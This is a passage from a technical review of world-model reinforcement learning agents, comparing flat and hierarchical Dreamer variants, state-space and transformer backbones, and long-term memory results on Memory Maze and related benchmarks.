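Tracking the agent's own movement is another way to tell similar places apart. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, trained a separate network to estimate position from velocity alone, then trained an image-predicting model to keep its latent state consistent with that estimate. In a simulated environment where many places looked alike, this reduced next-image prediction error by 41.8%. It reduced the error in estimating position from the latent state by only 14.1%, so much of the ambiguity may have remained. The model isn't an RSSM, but the result suggests that position tracking can help without any higher level.

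Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, directly tested recurrent world models in their Aliased Maze, which has 64 cells and repeated corridor textures, so distinct places look nearly identical but require different actions. They compared several standard designs with their own, CLWM, which is also a single-level RSSM. During training, CLWM imagines many eight-step action sequences from the same starting point, and the simulator provides the cell where each sequence would actually end. An extra loss then pushes imagined futures apart if they end in different cells, especially when the images look alike.

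The table shows success rates in the default maze and in the version with the most aliasing. Separability is the probability that two imagined futures with different outcomes are further apart in latent space than two with the same outcome, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Success, default maze | Success, most aliasing | Separability, default maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM trained mainly on reconstruction | 52.4% | 38% | 0.58 |
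| Dreamer-style | 65.7% | about 50% | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC-style | 67.3% | 55% | 0.70 |
| CLWM | 78.9% | 66% | 0.86 |

The reconstruction model's low separability is fairly direct evidence that an RSSM can blur differences between futures that matter for choosing actions. CLWM's improvement shows that a different training signal can help a flat model considerably.

The evidence that CLWM works by resolving aliasing is weaker. If it did, its advantage should grow as more places look alike, but its lead over the TD-MPC-style agent was 11.6 points in the default maze and 11 points with the most aliasing. CLWM was also the only design that received the true outcomes from the simulator as labels during training. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they need a comparison in which the other agents get the same labels. Their ablations partly address this. With the labels but without the pairs of futures that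 look alike and end differently, CLWM's success rate in the default maze fell to 69.1%, close to that of the best other design.

Poor performance in a maze doesn't prove that a model has merged places. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the outputs of a transformer trained on routes through New York and concluded that the reconstructed map was far from the real one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) looked inside the version trained on random walks and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. Intervening on this internal map changed how the model navigated, so the model was using it. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from losing its place on a good map. A Dreamer agent could fail in the same way if its world model represents both purple rooms correctly but its h places the robot in the wrong one.

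## Tests of long-term memory in mazes

A Dreamer agent can return to a door it passed several minutes ago only if h holds both the layout of the building and the agent's position. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, a benchmark that measures how well agents can do this. Dreamer, which Lillicrap and Hafner had also developed, had the lowest score on the benchmark's largest maze.

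### What the score measures

Every episode takes place in a new random maze with three to six coloured objects. The walls and objects stay in place throughout the episode. The agent receives first-person images, and the border colour shows which object to find next. When the agent touches that object, it gets a reward of 1 and the environment picks a new target at random. Touching any other object has no effect. The score is the number of targets the agent reaches in a fixed time.

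| Maze | Rooms | Objects | Steps per episode | Best possible score | Steps per target at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 3–4 | 3 | 1,000 | 34.8 | 29 |
| 11×11 | 4–6 | 4 | 2,000 | 58.0 | 34 |
| 13×13 | 5–6 | 5 | 3,000 | 74.5 | 40 |
| 15×15 | 9 | 6 | 4,000 | 87.7 | 46 |

The best possible scores come from an oracle that has the full floor plan from the start and always takes the shortest path. An agent with a good memory can come close by exploring the maze once and then going directly to each target, while one with no memory has to search the maze again every time.

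Exploration matters much less here than in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may never find the first reward. Because the mazes are random, the agent sometimes starts close to the right object, so it soon learns to go to a target it can see. After that, it can improve mainly by remembering. Pasukonis and colleagues also recorded a human player, who collected rewards slowly early in each episode and faster later, as one would expect if the score depends on memory.

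Evidence from a different simulator supports this reading. Musil, Kotík and colleagues (2026), in *ForagerSim*, rebuilt the layout of the largest maze but replaced the camera with simple distance sensors. Agents could collect the objects in any order, and each object disappeared once touched. PPO, a model-free agent with no memory, scored 309, compared with 320 for DreamerV3 and 339 for a human. The layout itself therefore requires little memory, and the original task is demanding because agents must return to particular objects on request.

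### The first results

Pasukonis and colleagues tested DreamerV2 with its memory enlarged to 2,048 units. They trained it on 48-step sequences, each starting with an empty state. They also tested a version with truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT), which works through whole episodes in order and carries the state from the end of one sequence into the next.

As with DreamerV3's stored states, gradients stop at the boundary between sequences, but the model can still learn to keep and use whatever h already contains.

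The table shows average scores after 100 million steps. The human scores come from one person, who played ten episodes in each size of maze.

| Agent | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA (model-free) | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer with TBTT | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer with TBTT and object-location loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

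In the smallest maze, Dreamer with TBTT beat the human and nearly matched the oracle. In the largest, it took about 700 steps to reach each target, while the human took about 59. A flat model can evidently remember a maze of three or four rooms, but it fails with nine.

### Training signal and capacity

For the experiment in the last row of the table, Pasukonis and colleagues added a loss that trains the world model to predict where each object is relative to the agent. The memory stayed the same size, but the score rose to the human level on the 11×11 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 on the largest maze. This agent had an unfair advantage because it learned from object locations that only the simulator could provide. Still, the result shows that the ordinary training loss had left some of the memory's capacity unused.

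IMPALA's score supports the same conclusion. Its recurrent memory has only 256 units, an eighth as many as Dreamer's, and enlarging it didn't help. Yet IMPALA scored three times as high as Dreamer with TBTT on the largest maze. Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that model-free training tends to make a network retain only what the task requires, while Dreamer's world model is trained to retain everything it observes.

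In a separate, direct test of what the memory contains, Pasukonis and colleagues trained several models on recordings of a scripted walker, froze them, and trained a second network to predict the objects' locations from each model's state. In the largest maze, always guessing the average location gave a mean squared error of 64.8. The error was 33.8 for an RSSM with TBTT and 34.9 for a simpler recurrent network. When they trained the simpler network directly on the object locations, its error fell to 9.2, so its architecture could hold far more information about the objects than it normally learned to.

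The walls are harder to predict. Direct training raised the accuracy of wall predictions in the largest maze from 80.2% to 88.5%, where guessing the average layout already gives 78.3%. Capacity may be a limit here. The recordings, which are only 1,000 steps long, may also not have always shown the whole maze.

### How state-space layers carry information further

An ordinary recurrent network passes its memory through a nonlinear function at every step, and training sends gradients back through all of these functions. If each step shrinks a gradient by 5%, only 0.6% of it is left after 100 steps. Because of this vanishing gradient problem, the network gets almost no training signal for storing information it will need 100 steps later.

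A structured state-space layer updates its memory x with a linear equation instead:

xₙ = Axₙ₋₁ + Buₙ

yₙ = Cxₙ + Duₙ

Here u is the layer's input, y is its output, and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. An input from k steps ago contributes AᵏBu to the current memory. If A were a single number, a value of 0.95 would leave 0.6% of the input after 100 steps, whereas 0.999 would leave 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. In S4, the starting values of A come from a mathematical theory of how to summarise a long signal in a fixed number of coefficients, so the layer can carry distant inputs forward before any training. Nonlinear functions are applied between layers, so they don't interfere with memory as it passes from one step to the next.

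Because the recurrence is linear, a computer can compute all the steps of a recorded sequence in parallel, which makes it practical to train on sequences of more than 1,000 steps. In imagination, the layer runs one step at a time like any recurrent network. A transformer avoids fading altogether by using earlier inputs directly, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the sequence length, so in long episodes it usually has to drop the oldest inputs.

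*Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) compared the three designs in mazes of two, four and ten rooms based on Memory Maze. A scripted agent visited every room once, then repeated the tour in the same order. The models received the images from the first tour, but for the second they received only the actions and had to predict the images. The mazes were deterministic and the first tour had revealed everything, so a model with perfect memory and no prediction errors could have predicted every image correctly.

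| Model | Two rooms (200 predicted steps) | Four rooms (500) | Ten rooms (900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM with TBTT | 62.2 | 219.4 | 323.1 |
| Transformer | 62.9 | 224.4 | 360.4 |
| S4WM (state-space layers) | 27.3 | 44.0 | 224.4 |

The numbers are mean squared errors in the predicted images. The RSSM and the transformer made large errors within 50 steps, while S4WM stayed fairly accurate for 500. The encoder and decoder did not cause these errors, since all three models could reconstruct images they were given with errors below 3. In the ten-room maze, all three models predicted poorly.

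Deng and colleagues also tested reward prediction in a two-dimensional corridor. The agent had to remember the colour of a square at one end and keep track of its own position as it moved to the other. S4WM predicted the reward correctly every time in imagination, even in a corridor 400 tiles long, while the other two models did no better than guessing. In the shortest corridor, the transformer predicted the reward perfectly when it was given every image, but its accuracy fell to 51% when it had to imagine the last 51 steps, because it lost track of the agent's position.

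The comparison with S4WM put the transformer at a disadvantage, because Deng and colleagues limited its stored context to 128 steps so that its speed and memory use would match S4WM's. In *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models*, a 2025 paper on video prediction, models had to retrace a recorded path through Memory Maze for 400 frames. A model with state-space layers did nearly as well as a transformer that had access to the entire recording.

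### Recall to Imagine and TWISTER

S4WM's main tests involved no policy, so they don't show whether the better predictions lead to better scores. Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) answered this in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* with Recall to Imagine (R2I), a version of DreamerV3 with state-space layers in place of its recurrent network. Its encoder computes z from the image alone, without h, so that training can process all steps in parallel. R2I trains on sequences of 1,024 steps instead of 64, but its imagined futures still last 15 steps.

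In a simple test where a cue at the first step determines the right action at the last, DreamerV3 succeeded with gaps of up to about 30 steps. R2I handled much longer gaps, and Samsami and colleagues estimate its memory at roughly 100 steps. A Memory Maze episode is much longer than that, but an agent in a maze keeps passing the same objects, which probably refreshes its memory of them.

After 400 million steps, R2I beat the human on the three smaller mazes. On the largest it scored 42.0, compared with 67.7 for the human and about 27.5 for IMPALA with the same amount of experience.

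In R2I, the output h of the state-space layers is separate from their internal memory x. When the policy received h but not x, learning could break down in tasks that required memory, even though the world model still had the information. This matters for any agent with a long memory, because its policy can make little use of a memory it can't access.

Another agent, TWISTER, improves on DreamerV3 using a transformer instead of state-space layers. Burchi and Timofte (2025), who introduced it in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, argue that consecutive frames are so similar that predicting the next one teaches a model little. TWISTER therefore also learns to pick out the correct future state, up to ten steps ahead, from a batch of alternatives.

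In later tests on the largest maze, after 100 million steps, TWISTER scored 23.1 and R2I 20.3, compared with 6.0 for DreamerV3 with TBTT. DreamerV3 had the largest world model, with 201 million parameters against 59 million for TWISTER and 93 million for R2I, so size doesn't explain the ranking. TWISTER and R2I both trained on sequences of 1,024 steps, which may have mattered as much as the change of architecture, but no experiment varied sequence length and architecture separately.

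### Learning the maze during the test

Those later tests come from Burchi and colleagues. Their main contribution is the method described earlier, in which an agent copies its networks at the start of each episode and keeps training the copies as it acts. The copies' weights can then store the layout of the current maze, so h doesn't have to hold all of it. Half of each training batch comes from the current episode and half from old recordings. The encoder and decoder stay frozen, on the reasoning that a new maze has a new layout but the same kinds of walls and objects. When the episode ends, the agent discards the copies.

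The table shows scores in Memory Maze without and with this extra training.

| Agent | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 with TBTT | 32.7 → 32.5 | 33.0 → 37.8 | 22.1 → 32.5 | 6.0 → 7.9 |
| TWISTER | 28.2 → 30.6 | 33.5 → 42.1 | 29.7 → 42.3 | 23.1 → 31.5 |
| R2I | 32.5 → 32.3 | 45.9 → 47.8 | 45.9 → 53.0 | 20.3 → 29.3 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 → 33.8 | 52.3 → 52.4 | 60.1 → 63.0 | 42.0 → 54.1 |
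| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

(All agents trained for 100 million steps except where the table gives a different number.)

The method helps most where the agents had been furthest from a perfect score, except for DreamerV3 on the largest maze. DreamerV3 rarely found its targets there, so it may also have seen too little of the maze to learn the layout.

DreamerV3 gained far more in the two-dimensional version, where the agent sees the three-by-three block of tiles around it from above. On the largest of these mazes, DreamerV3's score rose from 46.2 to 185.0, TWISTER's from 72.0 to 240.1, and R2I's from 171.6 to 244.3. TWISTER and R2I thus exceeded the human's score of 201.0.

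The improvement came from data about the current maze, not simply from more training. When Burchi and colleagues gave the agents the same number of extra updates on old recordings alone, DreamerV3 scored 47.0, TWISTER 69.2 and R2I 171.7 in the largest two-dimensional maze, almost exactly what they had scored with no extra updates. Training on the current episode alone worked less well than the mixture, and left DreamerV3 at 117.6, because the networks overfitted to the first few things the agent saw.

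The benefit of the updates also grew during the episode, as it should if the weights are accumulating information about the maze. By the end of 4,000 steps in the largest three-dimensional maze, R2I was collecting rewards 53.7% faster with the updates than without them.

Burchi and colleagues measured prediction error by having R2I imagine 64 steps and comparing its predicted states with the states it inferred from the real images. The error grew rapidly after about 20 steps without the updates but stayed much lower with them, and the average KL divergence fell from 54.2 to 29.3. Some of what looks like compounding error in a maze therefore comes from missing information about the layout, without which the model can't reliably predict what lies around the next corner.

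However, these error measures don't rank the agents in the same order as their scores. DreamerV3 had a lower KL divergence than R2I (21.7) and its predicted images were closer to the real ones, but it scored 6.0, compared with 42.0 for R2I. KL values are hard to compare between models with different latent states. Image error can also mislead, because a small missing object barely changes it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from memory in the usual sense. The policy and value function train during the episode too, so the agent gets to practise in an imagined copy of that particular maze. An episode in the largest maze took R2I 0.65 hours, or about 0.6 seconds per step, which is too slow for a maze meant to run at four steps per second.

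### Remembering a place and using the memory

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, took a more direct approach and gave DreamerV3 an explicit 48-byte list of where it had seen each object. One network detects objects in the camera image and another estimates the agent's movements. When the agent imagines turning left, the system recalculates the target's direction and distance.

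In the experiments on the 13×13 maze, all versions of the agent received the same stored facts and a million steps of training, but they differed in how they could use those facts. When the facts were available only as part of the agent's observations, it scored 14.2. When the policy and value function could also read the updated direction and distance during imagination, it scored 23.4. The full method, which also gives this information to the reward head and trains that head on imagined sequences, scored 30.4. If the reward head can't detect that an imagined robot has just reached a remembered tile, the policy won't learn to go back there.

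Ordinary DreamerV3 scored 2.9 after the same million steps, but the comparison is uneven. Li and colleagues trained the detection and movement networks in advance with labels from the simulator, and the step count doesn't include the data used for that training.

The agent still has a single level and a single time step, but its list of positions is a small map, so it isn't flat in every sense. It resembles the agent with a map but no hierarchy that a fair test of hierarchy would need for comparison. Its results suggest that a hierarchical agent with a map could do much better than DreamerV3 because of the map, even if its levels didn't help.

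### What still separates the agents from the human

DreamerV2, DreamerV3, TWISTER and R2I all have one level and one time step. Among agents with this design, the best score on the largest maze rose from 5.6 to 54.1. Much of Dreamer's original deficit therefore came from failing to learn and retain the layout, a problem that de Tinguy and colleagues do not distinguish from flatness in their criticism. The exact share is uncertain because the best agent also had four times as much training experience.

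In the largest maze, the score of 54.1 is still below the human score of 67.7. R2I beats the human in a two-dimensional maze with the same number of rooms and objects, but that maze has shorter trips as well as simpler images. The oracle needs about 13 steps per target in two dimensions and 46 in three. Dreamer imagines 15 steps ahead, which covers a typical trip in the two-dimensional maze but only about a third of one in the three-dimensional maze, so it has to rely on the value function for the rest. The remaining gap could come from harder images, errors in tracking position or longer trips, and only the longer trips would be a clear reason to add a higher level.

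Better memory training doesn't always help. Musil and colleagues built a maze whose four arms each lead to a smaller maze, and had the agent alternate between a random location and its home. DreamerV3 scored 272 and a human 1,133. They then started with an easier maze and made it harder as DreamerV3 improved. They also tried truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT) and training sequences of 256 steps, but every version got stuck at about half the full difficulty. One wrong turn in a maze like this can cost an agent hundreds of steps, so the failures could come from poor planning or exploration as well as poor memory.

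None of these experiments adds a higher level to an agent while keeping its memory the same, so they can't show whether adding one would close the gap.

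## Hierarchical versions of Dreamer

Several groups have added a higher level to Dreamer while keeping its recurrent model and its learning from reward. The new level can go in the policy or in the world model. In a hierarchical policy, one network chooses subgoals and another chooses the actions that should reach them, but both can rely on an ordinary flat world model. In a hierarchical world model, an upper level predicts over longer stretches of time, but the agent may still have a single policy that picks one action at a time. De Tinguy and colleagues object to flat latent states, so only a hierarchical world model answers their criticism directly. (*H-JEPA* (2026) and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) use levels differently, to plan towards a goal without learning a policy from reward.)

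### Director's manager and worker

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, gave DreamerV2 a hierarchical policy and named the result Director. Its world model is still a flat RSSM, with a latent state s of 1,024 numbers. Choosing a goal directly in that space would mean choosing 1,024 numbers at once. A goal autoencoder therefore learns to compress recorded latent states into eight variables with eight classes each, which leaves 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible goals. Director then acts as follows:

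1. The world model updates s from the new camera image.
2. Every eighth step, a policy called the manager picks a class for each of the eight variables.
3. The goal decoder turns these classes back into 1,024 numbers, the goal g.
4. A second policy, the worker, receives s and g and chooses the actions until the manager picks a new goal.

For the robot, g could be the latent state it would have in front of the next door. The goal can be more than eight steps away, and the manager often picks the most distant goal the worker can reach.

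The worker gets no reward for the task itself. Its reward measures how well the state after each action matches the goal:

r = (g / m) · (s / m)

Here m is the length of g or s, whichever is larger. The reward is 1 if s equals g, 0.5 if s points in the same direction as g but is half as long, and 0 if the two vectors are at right angles. The manager receives the task reward plus a small exploration bonus, equal to the goal autoencoder's error in reconstructing the current state. The autoencoder trains on recorded experience, so a large error usually means the agent has rarely been in such a state.

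Both policies learn from the same 16-step imagined rollouts, each of which contains only two of the manager's decisions. Value functions estimate the rewards beyond that, as in Dreamer. As published, the equations apply the discount factor of 0.99 once per manager decision, or once every eight steps. A reward 800 steps away therefore keeps 37% of its weight for the manager, compared with 0.03% for a flat agent with the same discount factor. This difference alone could explain some of Director's advantage on long tasks. A useful comparison would be a flat agent with a discount factor of about 0.9987, which would value distant rewards as much as the manager does.

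### Ant mazes, pin pads and standard tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four mazes of increasing size, in which a four-legged robot must walk to a fixed goal. The agent sets the torque at every joint 50 times a second, using a first-person camera and readings from the robot's body. An episode lasts 3,000 steps, and the agent gets a reward only while the robot is touching the goal. In five training runs per maze, Director learned to reach the goal in all four mazes, while DreamerV2 learned to reach it only in the smallest. Plan2Explore, a flat agent that gets a bonus for reaching states where the predictions of several learned models differ, made some early progress in the smallest maze, but its movements were so erratic that the robot often flipped over.

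In the pin-pad tasks, the agent moves a square across a screen and has to step on three to six coloured pads in the right order. It gets 10 points for a complete sequence and nothing for a partial one. DreamerV2 sometimes found the sequence with three pads but never with more. Plan2Explore did much better with three, got some reward with four, struggled with five and failed with six. Director learned all four versions.

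Neither test requires much memory. The walls of the ant mazes have different colours to help the robot work out where it is, and the pin-pad screen shows which pads the agent has already pressed. Confusion between places that look alike therefore can't explain why DreamerV2 failed.

The hierarchy brought little or no gain on standard tasks. Director learned many of the usual Atari games, control tasks and three-dimensional environments even though its worker didn't receive the task reward, but it did somewhat worse than DreamerV2. When Hafner and colleagues also gave the worker the task reward, the gap closed, and Director's median score on 55 Atari games was higher than DreamerV2's. Most of these tasks don't need long plans, so the result mainly shows that the extra level doesn't hurt performance.

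### Separating levels from exploration

Director has both a manager and an exploration bonus, while DreamerV2 has neither. An ablation in the ant maze helps to separate the two.

| Policy | No exploration bonus | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | DreamerV2 learned only the smallest maze | Plan2Explore didn't fully learn any maze |
| Manager and worker | Director failed in the ablation | Director learned all four mazes |

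Neither the bonus nor the hierarchy was enough alone, though the comparison is less clean because Plan2Explore used a different bonus from Director. When Hafner and colleagues also gave the bonus to the worker in the ablation, its leg movements became chaotic and it learned less. This suggests that the combination works because a manager that looks for new places explores better than a policy that looks for novelty in each small movement.

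This is an advantage of having levels in the policy, but it is poor evidence against flat latent states, because Director's latent state is flat. Director's success shows that an RSSM can hold enough information to solve these tasks once the agent has explored well. The maze test by de Tinguy and colleagues didn't separate the effect of levels from the effect of exploration either.

A fairer test gives every agent the same exploratory experience. In *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Pin Pad tasks with three, four and five pads. Before training, they filled each agent's replay buffer with a million steps collected by Plan2Explore. Director no longer outperformed DreamerV2. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that Director's earlier lead came from better exploration, which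 agrees with the ablation. They also used smaller networks than the original study and trained Director more often, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

### An upper level with a fixed clock

Gumbsch and colleagues ran this test to evaluate their own method, THICK, which builds the hierarchy into the world model. *Orbis 2* (2026), a paper on driving, therefore classes Director as a hierarchical planner and THICK as a world model with abstract latent spaces.

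THICK tries to improve on an earlier design from *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (Saxena, Ba and Hafner, 2021), which stacked several RSSMs to predict video. In the usual three-level version, the lowest level updates its state every frame, the middle one every 6 frames and the top one every 36. Each level keeps its state between updates, and its predictions also depend on the state of the level above it.

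The slow levels are better suited to storing lasting facts because they update less often. To retain a wall colour for 360 frames, the lowest level would have to carry it through 360 updates, but the top level through only ten. Each update also adds a KL term to the training loss, so information kept at the top level is penalised less often. Saxena and colleagues found that the slow levels contained information such as the wall colours of a maze, while the fast levels contained information such as the camera's position.

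"Clockwork Variational Autoencoders" compares five models on four sets of videos, ranking them on four measures of image quality. The Clockwork model's average rank was 2.25 (lower is better), and an ordinary RSSM's was 2.75. A version with the same levels, all updating at every frame, averaged 2.62, so most of the improvement came from updating the higher levels less often. In videos of two moving digits, the Clockwork model preserved the digits' identities for all 1,000 frames, while the others lost them within about 300. In two-room mazes, it kept the wall and floor patterns for 200 frames and the RSSM did not.

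The Clockwork model's advantage over the RSSM did not hold on every dataset. The two had almost the same scores on Minecraft videos, and the RSSM was better on two of the four measures on videos of people walking and boxing. The models also received no actions and controlled nothing. Better memory for wall colours should help an agent, but the study didn't test this.

### An upper level that waits for something to change

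An upper level that updates at fixed intervals ignores when events happen. If a robot needs 5 steps to reach one door and 50 more to reach the next, an upper level that updates every 36 steps will miss the first door and update partway to the second. THICK instead learns from data when to update its upper level.

It adds a third part to Dreamer's latent state, a context c of 16 numbers, and a gate Λ that controls when c can change:

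cₜ = Λₜ ĉₜ + (1 − Λₜ) cₜ₋₁

The network computes a candidate context ĉ at every step. Each number in the context c has a gate, and the number keeps its old value when its gate is exactly 0. Training penalises every open gate. The model could avoid this penalty by never using c and keeping everything in h, so Gumbsch and colleagues also train it to make a rougher set of predictions without h, with c as the only memory.

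In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, the context tended to change when the agent picked up an item, opened a door or entered a new area. The upper level learns to predict the sampled state z and the agent's action just before the next such change, as well as the number of steps until then and the reward collected on the way. Since several outcomes are possible, it learns to sort them into three or five categories, which serve as high-level actions. One might mean "leave the room" and another "attack the monster". The lower level then predicts how the context will change.

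THICK Dreamer uses these jumps only to train its value function, and it has a single flat policy. For every imagined state, it mixes Dreamer's λ-return with a long-range estimate:

V = 0.9 V_short + 0.1 V_long

V_long = r + γ^Δ (r′ + γv′)

In the second equation, r is the discounted reward before the context changes, Δ is the number of steps until the change, r′ is the reward at the change and v′ is the value afterwards. Suppose the robot is 20 steps from a door, there is no reward on the way, and the value beyond the door is 0.8. With γ at 0.99, V_long is about 0.65. The 15 imagined steps end before the door, so if the λ-return is only 0.10, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.65 ≈ 0.155. The new estimate directly includes the value beyond the door, though V_long has a weight of only 0.1.

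### Where THICK beat flat Dreamer

THICK Dreamer learned at least as well as DreamerV2 on every MiniHack task, and its lead was larger on tasks with more subgoals. One task required five subgoals, including floating over water, fetching a key and pushing a boulder out of the way. Director outperformed both on a simple task with one key and one door, but it failed to learn the other tasks.

Gumbsch and colleagues also varied the distance directly, by placing a key and a door at opposite ends of a corridor and changing its length. In corridors of six cells or more, THICK's advantage tended to grow with length. At eleven cells, both agents failed to find the reward in most runs.

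The pin-pad results are the best evidence in this group that a hierarchical world model helps, because both agents started with the same exploratory recordings. The table shows how many further steps each agent needed to reach 95% of the highest average reward in the experiments.

| Pads | Exploratory steps provided | THICK Dreamer | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 250,000 | 200,000 | 280,000 |
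| Four | 500,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Four | 1,000,000 | 140,000 | 200,000 |
| Five | 250,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Five | 500,000 | 260,000 | 360,000 |
| Five | 1,000,000 | 340,000 | 590,000 |

With three pads, THICK Dreamer and DreamerV2 learned equally fast. With four or five, THICK Dreamer needed 28–42% fewer steps when the task was learnable. DreamerV2 eventually learned the same tasks, so the upper level sped up learning but didn't make any additional tasks learnable.

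Two ablations help explain the gain. Adding the context to DreamerV2 without the upper level made no difference on one task and helped slightly on another, so most of the benefit comes from the long-range value estimates. Gumbsch and colleagues also made DreamerV2's networks up to four times as wide, which didn't help on the dungeon task they tried, so extra capacity is an unlikely explanation. They didn't test a flat Dreamer with a longer imagination horizon, which would also spread values faster. They argue that longer rollouts would be less accurate, but don't measure how much this would matter here.

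The upper level can also set subgoals for online planning. Gumbsch and colleagues compared PlaNet with a hierarchical version on four robot-arm tasks. The hierarchical version first searches over high-level actions to choose a subgoal, then searches for movements that approach it. The two did equally well at pushing a puck when every movement towards the target earned a reward. The hierarchical version did better when the reward came only at the target, and on two longer tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball.

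### Fast and slow memory on a real robot

Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, tested a two-level RSSM on a wheeled robot in a room with similar black chairs along three walls. Both levels update at every step. The fast level has a time constant of 4, so its units move roughly a quarter of the way to their new values each time, while the slow level has a time constant of 64 and its units move roughly a sixty-fourth of the way. A separate network proposes eight action sequences, the world model predicts their outcomes, and the robot chooses the sequence with the lowest expected free energy, the measure that de Tinguy and colleagues also use. Dreamer instead learns a policy from reward.

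The robot had to find the place shown in a goal image. In half of the 36 trials, it started facing a wall of chairs, so it had to look around to work out where it was.

| Version | All trials | Facing the chairs | Facing the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level RSSM | 75% | 78% | 72% |
| Ordinary RSSM | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| Two-level RSSM, no exploration term | 53% | 28% | 78% |

The second level raised the success rate by 11 percentage points, but that is only four more successful trials out of 36 and could easily be due to chance. The exploration term made a much clearer difference when the robot was facing the chairs, raising successes from 5 to 14 out of 18 trials.

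The slow level's learned representation is more encouraging. As the robot drove round the room, the slow state traced a closed loop, as a representation of position would, while the fast state didn't. Yokozawa and colleagues also show predicted images that stayed coherent for more than 100 steps, though some later fell behind the real ones or jumped to another part of the room. The model had trained on 100 minutes of driving in the same room, so it could store the layout in its weights. In a new building, it would have to keep the layout in its latent state.

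### Levels without separate time scales

*DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes Hieros, an agent that imagines futures at several time scales using state-space layers. *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResDreamer, a hierarchical version of DreamerV3 whose levels all run at the same speed. Each upper level learns to reconstruct the errors in the image produced by the level below. The agent also imagines the next few frames, adds the upper level's corrections to those frames, and uses the result as extra input.

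On five Minecraft combat tasks, a two-level ResDreamer with 92 million parameters did better on average than DreamerV3 with 109.5 million, and adding a third level improved the results further. A version with 193 million parameters was the only agent to defeat the shulker, a monster that fires guided projectiles, within a million steps. When Xu and colleagues gave ordinary DreamerV3 its own imagined frames as input, it still did worse than ResDreamer, so the benefit doesn't come from the imagined frames alone. But these fights depend on reacting to what the enemy is about to do. They don't test whether an agent can plan a long route or remember a building, so they leave the criticism by de Tinguy and colleagues largely unanswered.

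### What an extra level costs

Every added level needs its own settings. THICK depends on how strongly it penalizes changes to the context, and Gumbsch and colleagues set this penalty between 1 and 25 depending on the group of tasks. If the penalty is too weak, the context changes at every step and the upper level predicts only one step ahead. If it is too strong, the context never changes and the upper level predicts an average of everything that might happen. Training also takes longer. Gumbsch and colleagues report 15 to 20 hours for DreamerV2 and 35 to 45 for THICK Dreamer, partly because of more detailed logging. ResDreamer's smaller version took 12.3 hours, about twice as long as DreamerV3.

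A manager can also set goals that the worker can't reach. Director's goal decoder produces a vector for any combination of classes, including combinations that match no possible situation. Gumbsch and colleagues found a related problem in MiniHack. Director learned more slowly when the agent, key and exit always started in the same places, and it didn't learn a short corridor task at all. The researchers suspect that the early recordings contained too little variety for the autoencoder to learn useful goals.

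Goals that aren't visible in the image may pose a further problem. Whether the agent is carrying a key may affect only a few of the numbers in h, and the goal autoencoder can drop them with little increase in its error. Similarly, even if h distinguishes the robot's two identical purple rooms, the compressed goal might not, and the worker would then earn the same reward for going to the wrong one.

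When the levels train together, each also has to adapt to changes in the other. Early in training, the manager may send the robot to a door that the worker can't yet reach, and learn that the door is a bad goal. By the time the worker can reach it, the manager may have stopped choosing it. Director reduces this problem by training the manager on fresh rollouts with the current worker, but the value of each goal still changes as the worker learns. In ResDreamer, Xu and colleagues found that the policy performed worse when given the latent states of all levels. They attribute this to a similar problem, in which the upper levels had to learn from errors that kept changing.

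In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) tried to avoid shifting targets by making the upper level independent of the worker's skill. They gave both the model and the policy two levels and cut recorded experience into fixed-length pieces. An autoencoder compressed the actions in each piece into one abstract action, and the upper RSSM learned to predict what each abstract action led to. The agent worked, but its final scores were no better than those of agents without the hierarchy.

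Schiewer and colleagues trace the main problem to the upper policy, which learned to exploit errors in the upper model. It could choose abstract actions unlike any that the autoencoder had produced from real movements, and the model's predictions for these could be far too optimistic. New recordings correct such errors in ordinary Dreamer but may not help here, because the worker carries out some other sequence of movements, which the autoencoder compresses into a different abstract action than the one the policy chose.

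## Hierarchical planners compared with flat ones

Hierarchical versions of Dreamer usually differ from the flat agent in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much the extra level contributes. Some studies from 2026 come closer to isolating its effect by comparing single-level and multi-level planners using the same recordings and often the same low-level world model.

These studies use JEPAs as world models rather than Dreamer, and their agents plan online towards a goal image, without a value function. The findings about prediction should largely apply to Dreamer too, because its RSSM also predicts the distant future through many small steps. The findings about search are less relevant, since Dreamer trains a policy and a value function instead of searching.

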